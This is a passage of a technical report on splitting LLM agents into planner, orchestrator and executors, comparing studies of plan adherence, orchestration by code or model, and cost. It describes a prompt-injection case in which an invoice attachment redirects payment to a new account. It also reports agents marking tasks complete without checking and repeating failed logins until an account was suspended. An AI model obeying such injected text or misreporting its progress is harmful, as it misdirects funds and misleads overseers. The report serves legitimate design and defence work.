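# Splitting LLM agents into planner, orchestrator and executors: reliability, recovery from failure and narrow tool scopes

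## How an LLM agent works and how it can be split into parts

An LLM agent is a program that carries out a task by running a large language model (LLM) in a loop and giving it software tools, such as an email search or a payment system. In the simplest kind, a single agent, one model plans, acts and has access to every tool. A split agent divides that work among a planner, which decides the steps, an orchestrator, which manages their execution, and executors, which each carry out one step with a few tools. Developers split agents in the hope of more reliable work, easier recovery from mistakes and tighter limits on what each part can do. Splitting requires extra model calls, and important information may be lost between the parts.

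### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first turns the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that one call to the model can use.

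A model cannot search a mailbox or move money itself, because it "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It can only write a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives each tool's description and results, but not its code. Because the program runs the operations, it can refuse any call the model writes.

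Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's monthly invoice. The agent has five tools: search email, read attachments, look up the supplier record, schedule a payment and send email. The job has five steps:

1. Search the company's email for this month's invoice from the supplier.
2. Read the attachment and take down the amount, the due date and the bank account.
3. Look up the supplier record and check that the bank account matches.
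4. Schedule the payment.
5. Email the supplier a confirmation.

A single agent starts with a prompt that contains general instructions, descriptions of the five tools and the company's request. The model responds with a call to the email search tool, with the supplier's name and the month as arguments. The program runs the search, adds the call and the messages it found to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. That is one pass through the agent loop. On the next pass, the prompt includes the message, which has an attachment, and the model responds with a call to read it. The loop normally ends when the model writes a message to the user without a tool call. It also ends if the model reaches its output limit or refuses to continue. Since the closing message may only be a question for the user, the loop ending doesn't mean the invoice has been paid.

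Each pass sends all the earlier text again, so the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of passes. If every pass adds 2,000 tokens, the twentieth prompt holds 40,000 tokens, but the twenty prompts together hold 420,000. Codex reduces the computation this requires with prompt caching, which reuses work from an earlier call as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Codex also replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Bolin lists changing the available tools mid-conversation among the changes that prevent the cache from being reused. A single agent that narrows its tools from step to step therefore has to repeat computation, while a component that starts with its own short prompt has much less to repeat.

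*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its best-known form. At step t, the agent chooses its next action based on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A, the ordinary actions, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An output from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation; it only adds to the context for the next pass. A plan in ReAct is a thought, stored in the context with search results and old tool calls, and no outside mechanism makes the next action follow it.

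The early gains from having models write out their thoughts were small on some tasks. With Google's PaLM-540B model, Yao and colleagues found that adding thoughts to actions raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, from 25.7% to 27.4%. They read a sample of failed runs by hand and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They reported much larger gains over earlier trained systems on ALFWorld, a text-based game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that performance in ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and not from alternating thought and action. This is a serious objection to the 2022 prompting method, but less so to the loop itself, which Codex still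 runs in much the same form.

### Planner, orchestrator and executor

The three components of a split agent differ in what each may decide. The planner decides the steps, their order and which of them depend on the results of others, but does not carry them out. For the invoice, a planner could write the five steps above without opening any email.

The orchestrator decides which step to start next, which executor gets it and what information to send with it. It then checks whether the result is good enough and either moves on, tries again, asks for a new plan or stops. The orchestrator can be another model or a little ordinary code. If step 1 finds two invoices for the same month, the orchestrator has to catch this before any money is sent.

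An executor receives instructions for one step, decides which of its tools to call and with what arguments, and returns a result. The executor for step 4 might have only the payment tool. Each transfer of instructions or results between components is called a handoff.

In practice, an executor built on a language model also does some planning. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-booking system in which a classical planning program decides that the trip needs a flight, and an LLM agent then chooses one that suits the budget from those available. The researchers deliberately gave the planning program no list of flights, because having to consider every carrier, departure time and layover could make it too slow to use. The executor's freedom is limited, though. In the invoice task, the payment executor may work out how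 to fill in the payment form, but it cannot decide whether step 3 comes first.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, divides the agent differently. A planner proposes actions, a tool router matches them to particular tools and rejects malformed or forbidden calls, and an execution gateway checks conditions and permissions before anything runs. In this report, the orchestrator and the program around each executor share the work that Nowaczyk gives to the router and gateway. He divides the agent this way to contain faults, so that if the planner invents a nonsensical action, the router can still reject it. He argues that reliability depends above all on architecture, and supports this with reasoning and a hypothetical agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. The paper states the case for splitting well but does not measure the benefit.

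A single agent using one model can plan, orchestrate and execute, as Codex does. Codex has a built-in tool called "update_plan" in the same list as its tool for running commands. The model writes its plan with one tool call, acts on it with the next, reads the results of both in the same context and decides when the work is done.

### How separate the parts are

A developer can also give one model three prompts, headed "planner", "orchestrator" and "executor". If the model sees the same conversation history and can call the same tools under all three, the roles differ only in their instructions. The "planner" can still schedule a payment, even if its prompt tells it not to.

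A somewhat stronger split gives the new agent different tools but keeps the conversation history. Handoffs in OpenAI's software kit for building agents work this way by default. The new agent takes over the conversation and sees everything that came before, unless the developer adds a filter. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI systems, has a similar default. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the receiving agent gets the shared message history, and its own messages go into that history when it finishes. Inspect removes only the system messages, the standing instructions written for each agent, because one agent's instructions easily confuse another. A developer can also filter out past tool calls.

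The strong version of a split separates both context and permissions. Anthropic describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, can call on subagents, each with its own context window, instructions, permissions and selection of tools. A subagent works outside the main conversation and returns only a summary.

Suppose the invoice attachment contains a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. If the agents share a history, the one with the payment tool reads that line and may treat it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If their contexts are separate, the payment executor might receive only an amount, a date and an account number from the supplier record, and never see the attachment. Separate permissions limit what an executor can do even if it follows an injected instruction, so an executor without the email tool cannot send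 email.

The strong version can leave an executor without information it needs. If the summary of the attachment omits that the invoice is in euros, the payment executor has no way to find out, whereas a shared history would have included the currency. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to hand work to another agent only when the next part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. By that test, there is a good case for giving the payment step its own executor, while the email search and the reading of the attachment could well stay together.

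### From robots to language models

The division between planning and execution is about fifty years older than LLM agents. *Shakey the Robot* describes a mobile robot, nicknamed Shakey, that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a limited ability to perceive its surroundings and could carry out tasks that needed planning. Its planning program, STRIPS, had a list for each action of the conditions that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action would add or remove. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true, and a second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan.

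Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX chose which action to run next. For a plan of n actions, it worked out a set of facts Kᵢ that had to be true before action i for the rest of the plan to work. The last set, Kₙ₊₁, contained the facts that proved the goal. PLANEX worked backwards from there, giving each Kᵢ the conditions for action i and everything in Kᵢ₊₁ that action i would not bring about. Before every move, it checked the sets from last to first. If all the facts in Kₙ₊₁ were true, the task was finished. Otherwise, PLANEX ran action i for the latest Kᵢ whose facts were all true, or called STRIPS for a new plan if there was no such set.

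That rule covers several situations in an expected run that Fikes describes, where a robot with a faulty map must push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box it did not know about, and PLANEX runs the same action again by a different route. Two of the boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX skips the push. Then the robot finds a door shut. No set of facts holds any longer, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors. PLANEX then resumes the original plan near its end. The same rule would stop an agent from paying the invoice twice, because the goal would already be true.

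In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that the monitor must establish three things at every step: whether the plan has had the expected results so far, which part of it should run next, and whether that part can run in the present state of the world. An LLM orchestrator has the same job but poorer ways of checking these things. PLANEX used a theorem prover to check explicit facts, although the facts could be wrong, as the faulty map shows. An LLM orchestrator often depends on an agent's own account of what has happened. Daneshi and colleagues warn that this account can be mistaken, in which case the orchestrator may never notice that it needs a new plan.

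By the 1990s, robot builders had settled on three layers. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a deliberator for slow work such as planning, a sequencer that chooses the robot's next behaviour and responds to what happens, and a controller made up of simple skills such as following a wall. At least three groups arrived at this design more or less independently. Because no skill can always avoid failure, Gat wanted skills to "fail cognizantly", meaning that a skill should always detect its own failure so that the layers above could recover. He also reports that Alfred, a robot built this way, was the only one to complete a coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest, using contest code that one person wrote in three days. A single robot's result at one contest doesn't show how much of the success was due to the architecture rather than the programmer.

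Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2023, in a strong form and a weak one. In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT breaks a request into a list of tasks, marks which tasks need the output of others, and picks a specialist model for each from the public collection on the website Hugging Face. The specialists then do the work. If the request is to draw a girl reading a book in the pose of a figure in another picture, one model extracts the pose and a second uses it to draw the new image. These executors are narrow by construction, since a model that detects poses can do nothing else.

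In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt. They told GPT-3 to devise a plan for a problem and then carry it out, in one answer and without tools. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems was 70.4% with the usual instruction to think step by step and 72.9% with the instruction to plan first. Adding more detailed instructions about variables and calculations raised it to 76.7%. The first gain is evidence for planning before acting, but not for splitting an agent into separate components, because the experiment didn't use any.

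The original reason for the layers does not carry over well to LLM agents either. Gat acknowledges that the layers exist because planning was slow compared with changes in the robot's surroundings, and that the controller could simply contain the planner if planning were fast enough. An invoice does not change while a model processes it, and a single agent can revise its plan on every pass through the loop. The case for splitting an LLM agent therefore depends on whether the split makes the agent succeed more often, whether it helps the agent recover when a step goes wrong, and whether it limits what each part can do.

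## Plans: what the planner writes and whether it is followed

A plan is a set of steps that a person or a program writes down before any of them run. Plans differ most in how far they bind the executor. At one extreme, the plan is only text in the context of the executor, which can freely skip or add steps. At the other, ordinary code issues the steps and blocks any tool call that isn't in the plan. One way to tell the two apart is whether anything would stop the invoice agent from scheduling the payment before looking up the supplier.

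### Lists, graphs and programs

The five numbered steps for paying the invoice are a list, which shows their order but not which steps depend on the results of others. An orchestrator that has only the list must run the steps one after another, and at step 4 a model still has to work out which amount and account to enter in the payment form.

A dependency graph supplies that information. The planner writes each step as a numbered tool call and uses the number as a placeholder wherever a later step needs a result that nobody knows yet. For the invoice, the graph might look like this:

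```
$1 = search_email("Harlow Paper", "March invoice")
$2 = read_attachment($1)
$3 = look_up_supplier("Harlow Paper")
$4 = compare_accounts($2, $3)
$5 = schedule_payment($2, $3)
$6 = send_email("Harlow Paper", $5)
```

The email search and the supplier lookup need no earlier results, so both can start at once, although the lookup came third in the list. The payment waits for `$2` and `$3`. (A real system would probably need one more step, to pull the amount and the date out of the attachment.)

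In this graph, the payment goes out whether or not the accounts match, because `$5` doesn't use `$4`. Adding `$4` to its arguments would make the payment wait for the comparison, but the payment would still go out if the result was "no match". To prevent that, the planner has to write a program, with a line that schedules the payment only if the accounts match. A program can also loop, for instance over two invoices from the same month. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, suggest that a system can prepare simple if-else branches in advance, but that for more complex branching it may be better to write a new plan once the results are in. Some security designs have the planner write the whole task as a restricted program, so that nothing the agent reads later can add a step.

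### Planning before any tool runs

LLM agents began using placeholders largely to save money. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) objected that a ReAct agent rereads its whole history at every step. Their Planner reads the question and writes all the steps in one go, before any tool runs. Each step has a short description, a tool call and a placeholder variable such as #E1, which stands for the evidence the call will return. Workers run the calls and fill in the variables, including wherever later calls refer to them. A Solver, which is another model call, then reads the question, the steps and the evidence and writes the answer.

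On a task with k steps, a ReAct agent reads roughly this many tokens of input:

k(Q + C + S) + Σ (k − j)(Tⱼ + Aⱼ + Oⱼ), summed over j = 1 to k − 1

Here Q is the question, C the general instructions and S the worked examples, while Tⱼ, Aⱼ and Oⱼ are the thought, action and observation at step j. ReWOO reads roughly:

2Q + 2C + S + Σ (Pⱼ + Eⱼ), summed over j = 1 to k

Pⱼ is the description of step j and Eⱼ is its evidence. ReWOO's total token use grows in proportion to k rather than k². With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, average use fell from 9,795 to 1,986 tokens. Prompt caching has since made rereading cheaper, so the financial saving would be smaller today.

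Accuracy also rose, which is more surprising because the Planner writes its plan without seeing any tool results. Xu and colleagues report that ReWOO beat ReAct by an average of 4.4 percentage points on six public benchmarks, although the accuracies in their results table give an average gain of 2.6 points. Tools did not always help. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% without tools, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

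To find out why ReWOO did better than ReAct, the researchers read 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct agents would often try one tool, then another, then the first again, until they ran out of context. ReWOO's weakness was planning steps around information that the tools didn't return. For example, a plan might look a person up on Wikipedia and then try to extract an age that wasn't in the result. When the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. ReWOO's Solver presumably got those answers from the model's own knowledge.

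Blind planning works badly when the agent has to look around first. Xu and colleagues describe a room in ALFWorld with twelve shelves, five drawers and four cabinets, where the agent must find a vase and put it in a safe. A planner that cannot see the vase has to list every place it might be. The invoice planner would also have to list every possible location if the invoice could be in an email, in a shared folder or on the supplier's website.

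LLMCompiler, built by Kim and colleagues, turns the plan into a graph and runs independent steps at the same time. Asked how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, its planner writes two searches, `$1` and `$2`, and a calculation, `$3`, that uses both. A Task Fetching Unit replaces the placeholders with real values and sends each task to the executor as soon as its inputs exist. This minimal orchestrator is a simple queue with no model in it. The planner can also send out tasks as it writes them, so the first search starts before the plan is complete. If the choice of next steps depends on earlier results, the executor sends those results back and the planner writes a new graph.

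LLMCompiler mainly improved speed and cost. On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, GPT-3.5 with LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as with ReAct and cost less than a third as much, but it was no more accurate (62.0%, against 62.5% for a ReAct agent whose prompt discouraged repeated calls and early stopping). On 113 questions with more complicated dependencies, LLMCompiler raised the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2 70B from 59.6% to 68.1% but barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's. Under ReAct, LLaMA-2 had repeated earlier calls on about a fifth of those questions. A fixed plan seems to have helped mainly where the model tended to get stuck. OpenAI had meanwhile released a feature that lets a model request several tool calls at once. Without a separate planner, this feature made the agent 1.6 times as fast on the comparison questions.

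### How often agents keep to a plan

In ReWOO and LLMCompiler, ordinary code carries out the plan, so the steps run as written. A developer can instead put the plan in a ReAct agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an agent follows its plan.

The experiment covered three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks: 134 household chores in ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 204 website tasks in WebArena, and 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran under three conditions. In the first, a ReAct agent had no declared plan. In the second, "Plan+ReAct", the model chose a type of plan and wrote a plan of that type, which the same ReAct agent received as text. In the third, the model chose a type of plan and ordinary code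 passed the task to an executor built for that type.

The model could choose from four types of plan. A predefined plan is a list of steps that never changes. With a sequential plan, the agent carries out one step at a time and can revise the rest after each. In a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and gives them to workers. Search means writing several alternative plans, running each from a fresh start and having a judge model pick the best run.

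To check the Plan+ReAct runs, the researchers wrote a program that matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. A run kept its plan's structure only if every step that called for an action had a match, in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed. The table gives the share of runs that kept the structure, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
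|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but this excludes the lowest result, Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. WebArena is the exception, with higher results. Some figures for the longest plans come from very few runs. Hierarchical plans fared especially badly on ALFWorld, where the three models followed between 0.8% and 11.4% of them, though these were also among the longest plans.

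Some of the decline with length follows from the rule. An agent with an independent 85% chance of matching each step would fully follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The ALFWorld figures fall faster than this. The rule also counts sensible departures as failures. Shakey's PLANEX program, for example, would have failed this check when it skipped a push because the boxes were already side by side.

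The checker is also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker scored 0.31 against one of them and 0.34 against the other, so it did about as well as a person at something people find hard to judge. The checker's figures are good evidence that agents often depart from their plans, and more often from long ones, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

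### What enforcing the plan achieves

Pasting the plan into the prompt made little difference to success rates. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate went from 44% to 48% on ALFWorld and from 38% to 36% on SWE-bench Verified. The executors that Oota and colleagues built for particular types of plan raised the rates to 92% on ALFWorld and 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

Those two figures come from the best of the four types on each benchmark, which were search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers knew which was best only after running all four. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the type itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena it reached 46%, compared with 47% when the plan was in the prompt.

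The search executor also had more attempts, running an average of 3.35 plans per task. To allow for this, the researchers ran the plain ReAct agent three times on each task and had the same judge pick a run. On ALFWorld that brought DeepSeek-V4 only to 53%, so extra attempts explain little of the 92%. On SWE-bench Verified it brought the plain agent to 41%, one point above search and three below the hierarchical executor. Search also needs an environment that the developer can reset between attempts. A payment to a supplier can't be reset this way, so an agent that tried three plans for the invoice could pay it three times.

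A developer can probably settle on one type of plan for each kind of work instead of picking a type for each task. DeepSeek-V4 solved 95% of the ALFWorld tasks with at least one of the four types, but three attempts with search alone solved 98% at least once. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 55% of the tasks with at least one of the four types and 54% with three attempts using the hierarchical executor. Most of the apparent benefit of using several types therefore comes from having more tries. When the models chose the type for each task, their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

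Better-looking plans did not lead to more success either. A judge model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes, and the correlation between score and success was never stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Most averages were above 2.4, so the judge's scores may have been too high to separate good plans from bad.

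It is less clear why enforcement helped. The hierarchical executor did best on SWE-bench Verified, but there it completed on average only 16% of its declared steps with DeepSeek-V4 (about two of nearly 14 per task) and 27% with Qwen. It kept the steps in order, but it can't have succeeded by carrying out the whole plan. The gain may come from dividing the work into small pieces and giving each its own worker. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of following a plan.

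The predefined executor, which never revises its list, solved 52–56% of the ALFWorld tasks and was the worst of the four types for two of the three models, as one would expect from ReWOO's trouble with the vase.

### Which role needs the stronger model

Separating planning from execution lets a developer use a different model for each. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 pairings of planner and executor on 84 tasks involving banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. The planner can inspect the environment but not change it. It writes a list of tool calls with their arguments, the expected outcomes and how to verify them. The executor's prompt instructs it to run the steps exactly in order, but nothing else enforces the plan.

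A weak planner generally reduced task completion more than a weak executor. With GPT-5-mini planning and the smaller GPT-5-nano executing, the system completed 71.8% of the tasks. With the roles reversed, it completed 48.7%, less than the 57.7% it completed with GPT-5-nano in both roles. With DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, it made little difference which one planned (75.0% with R1 planning, 78.1% with V3). Attacks on the planner also generally succeeded more often than attacks on the executor.

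Dong and colleagues then varied which component kept a record of earlier rounds on the same task. With GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-mini, success was 69.5% when neither kept one and 86.6% when only the planner did. Giving the executor its own record too did not raise success further (85.2%). The planner can write a new plan after each round, and without a record it could order a payment that the executor has already made. In one Gemini pairing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro planning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, success was higher when the two shared a record (79.6%) than when only the planner had one (57.5%).

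Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, found that the role which matters more depends on the work. They took a weak and a strong model and ran all four pairings. If a(S,W) is the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, and so on, the value of upgrading the planner is:

φ(planner) = ½[a(S,W) − a(W,W)] + ½[a(S,S) − a(W,S)]

This is the average of what a stronger planner adds to a weak executor and what it adds to a strong one. The formula for the executor works the same way. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, the four accuracies with two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model were:

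| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The stronger planner therefore lowered the score by 5.7 points, and the stronger executor raised it by 34.3. On MedAgentBench, where the main difficulty is selecting the right call to a medical records system, the planner added 29.0 points and the executor 3.0. The executor mattered more for mathematics and general tool use. For software repair with these small models, the planner added 20 points and the executor added none. With stronger models, each added more than 20.

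The same formula, applied to Dong and colleagues' figures, gives a fairer reading of PEAR. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, it gives 17.8 points for the planner and −5.3 for the executor. The values are 20.9 and 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and about zero and 3 for the two DeepSeek models. A strong planner mattered more than a strong executor on those office tasks for the GPT and Gemini models, but FinanceBench is a clear counterexample to any general rule.

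Cost is a separate reason to mix models. Jiang and colleagues found that the executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner, because it reads all the tool results. A cheap executor therefore saves the most, provided it is good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and the open model Qwen3.5-27B as executor scored 80.6% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude for both. Small planners can work too. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 4,000 plans, kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. This model matched GPT-3.5 as the ReWOO planner on three sets of questions.

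A developer can also have another model check the plan before anything runs. Jiang and colleagues tried this on MCP-Atlas, a general test of tool use, with the same executor in every run. With GLM-5.1's plans, the executor succeeded on 69.9% of tasks without a check and 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked the plans first. With GPT-5.4's plans, success fell from 80.4% to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked them. GPT-5.4 was the better planner, so a check seems worth having only from a model that could have written a better plan itself. Having that model check the plan instead of writing it can still save money, because reviewing a short plan takes less work than writing one.

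### Is a to-do list a plan?

The to-do list that Codex keeps with its "update_plan" tool has the form of a plan, but nothing would stop the agent from scheduling the payment before looking up the supplier, then rewriting the list so that the payment came first. The list is a plan only in the weakest sense, as a note that may influence the next action.

The nearest evidence on to-do lists is the Plan+ReAct condition, in which a model also wrote a plan and then acted with it in context. It suggests that agents will often not follow a to-do list and that the list alone will add little to success. The match isn't exact, because an agent can keep updating a to-do list, and each update puts a fresh copy near the end of the context, which could help the agent follow it. But being able to change the list also makes it easy to complete without solving the task. On ALFWorld, the sequential executor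 that Oota and colleagues built could revise its plan as it went, and it completed every step it declared but solved only 55–66% of the tasks.

The same list becomes binding if other code enforces it. For example, the program around the loop might refuse to run the payment tool until the supplier lookup has returned a matching account. The agent is still one model in one loop, but it can no longer pay first. The program must check the match itself, because if the model can mark step 3 complete without a check, the list binds the agent only when the model's report is true.

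## The orchestrator and what it passes to the executors

A program that blocks the payment tool until the bank accounts match does part of an orchestrator's job. Besides choosing steps and checking results, an orchestrator supplies each step's inputs, records what has happened and enforces limits on time and money. For the invoice, it would copy the amount from the attachment into the payment instructions, record that the payment has gone out so that no executor sends it again, and stop after, say, five failed email searches.

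Routers and workflow engines share some of the orchestrator's duties. A router only picks a component to handle a request, so it wouldn't detect a failed payment. A workflow engine keeps records and retries failed steps, but it runs a workflow that a person wrote in advance. An orchestrator may get a different plan for every task and, in some designs, can request a new one halfway through.

### Orchestrators written as code

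*HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) describes an orchestrator that contains no model. Its tools sit on separate servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. An MCP server can't call a tool on another server, so the design uses three layers to carry data between them.

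The planning layer is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner. It applies methods from a library, each of which breaks a large task into smaller ones, until every step is a single tool call. It contacts no servers while planning and, like ReWOO's planner, writes placeholders for the results, so a person can read the whole plan before anything runs.

The binding layer is a file that gives the server and tool for each step, and where in the tool's output to find the value that later steps need. For example, one entry specifies that a disease's ID comes from the first search result. The execution layer is a program that goes through the plan, calls each tool, stores the values and inserts them into later calls.

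A ReAct agent makes N + 1 model calls to run N steps, one before the first step and one after each result. This design makes two however long the plan is, one to request the plan and one to start it. Jacopin and colleagues ran a stored eight-step plan for breast cancer research three times on eight live biological databases. Each run took between 15 and 35 seconds and made the same calls in the same order, as expected from a program replaying a stored plan. The test shows that the design works on real servers, but the researchers did not test whether it works better than a model.

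This orchestrator can only respond to situations that someone foresaw. If there are two invoices in a month and the binding file for the invoice task takes the first message from the email search, the program pays that invoice and reports success. The orchestrator also never returns to the planner once the plan is running. Code can call for a new plan, as Shakey's PLANEX program did, but only if it has a test that detects the problem.

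### Models as orchestrators

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave the job to a model. Their Orchestrator, which is also the planner, directs four executors: a web browser, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal that runs the programmer's code. (The terminal has no model.) The Orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers, and works as follows:

1. It starts the task ledger by listing the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses.
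2. It adds a plan in ordinary language, with an executor for each step. The plan is only a hint, and neither the Orchestrator nor the executors have to follow it exactly.
3. It fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which executor should act next? What should that executor be told?
4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. As long as the count is no higher than two, it sends out the next instruction and returns to the five questions.
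5. Once the count passes two, it writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, then revises the task ledger and the plan. All the executors clear their contexts, and the Orchestrator returns to the five questions.

Suppose the email search finds nothing because the supplier now sends its invoices through a billing company. After three failed searches, the Orchestrator could write a new plan to look up the billing company's name in the supplier record. A code orchestrator would need a rule for this case.

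To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues swapped the Orchestrator for a simpler one that only chose which executor went next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, attached files and several steps of reasoning. The swap also removed the planning and the instructions to executors, so it doesn't show how much the ledgers contributed.

The ledgers did not stop the problems they were designed to catch. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the faults in the system's logs, and the most common was repeating actions that had already failed, followed by marking tasks complete without checking them. On one test website, the agents could not log in and kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. A limit in code on login attempts would have ended this sooner.

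In Magentic-One, the model that directs the work also judges whether the work is complete. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that keeps its ledger outside the model's context, with an ID, description, owner and status for every task. It reports that software checks the entries, which is meant to stop an agent from using vague language to claim progress it hasn't made. Such a check can confirm that a payment step has an owner and a status, but it would have to query the bank's records to confirm that the money has left the account.

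### Comparing code and models

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model should never control loops, branches or stopping. A model samples each decision from a probability distribution, so it will sometimes choose wrongly, and the chance of an error-free run falls with every step. At 99% accuracy per decision, a run of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no errors. But not every error makes a run fail, since a model that repeats a search by mistake can still finish the task. Code can also choose wrongly, and if it always takes the first search result, it will make the same mistake every time.

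Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared the two approaches directly. They had three models translate programs averaging 1,200 lines from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. They kept the prompts, tools and source programs the same, and varied whether code fixed the order of the tools and the rules for retrying or the model decided both.

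| Model | Test outputs correct, code orchestrator | Test outputs correct, model orchestrator | Runs passing every test, code orchestrator | Runs passing every test, model orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasise the advantages of the code orchestrator, which used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens and had slightly better results in its worst runs. But a company that wants a working program will care most about the share of runs that pass every test, which was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher when a model was the orchestrator. This may be because the model could choose a different repair after each failure. Translation also suits a code orchestrator unusually well, because the stages are known in advance and a test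 suite can check the result.

The two kinds can be combined. Magentic-One does this to some extent, since a model judges whether the team is stuck but a fixed threshold determines when it must replan. For the invoice, a model could decide where to look for the missing message, while code limits the number of searches and prevents duplicate payment.

### How many failures come from the orchestrator

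In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute most failures in split agents to the orchestrator. They built four systems, for research reports, programming, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved documents, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o in the executors. Annotators then classified each failure by hand as an orchestrator failure (bad planning or the wrong choice of executor) or an executor failure (bad use of a tool). On average, 67.7% were orchestrator failures. The share was highest in the document question-answering system (79.0%), where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

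This figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because it includes planning mistakes that would count as the planner's in a system with a separate one. The researchers also point out that an orchestrator often recovers from an executor's error by rearranging the remaining steps. The orchestrator then has more to keep track of, and if it later loses its place, the failure is attributed to it.

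The same study measured how uncertain orchestrators were about which executor to use next. If pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator picks executor i, its entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

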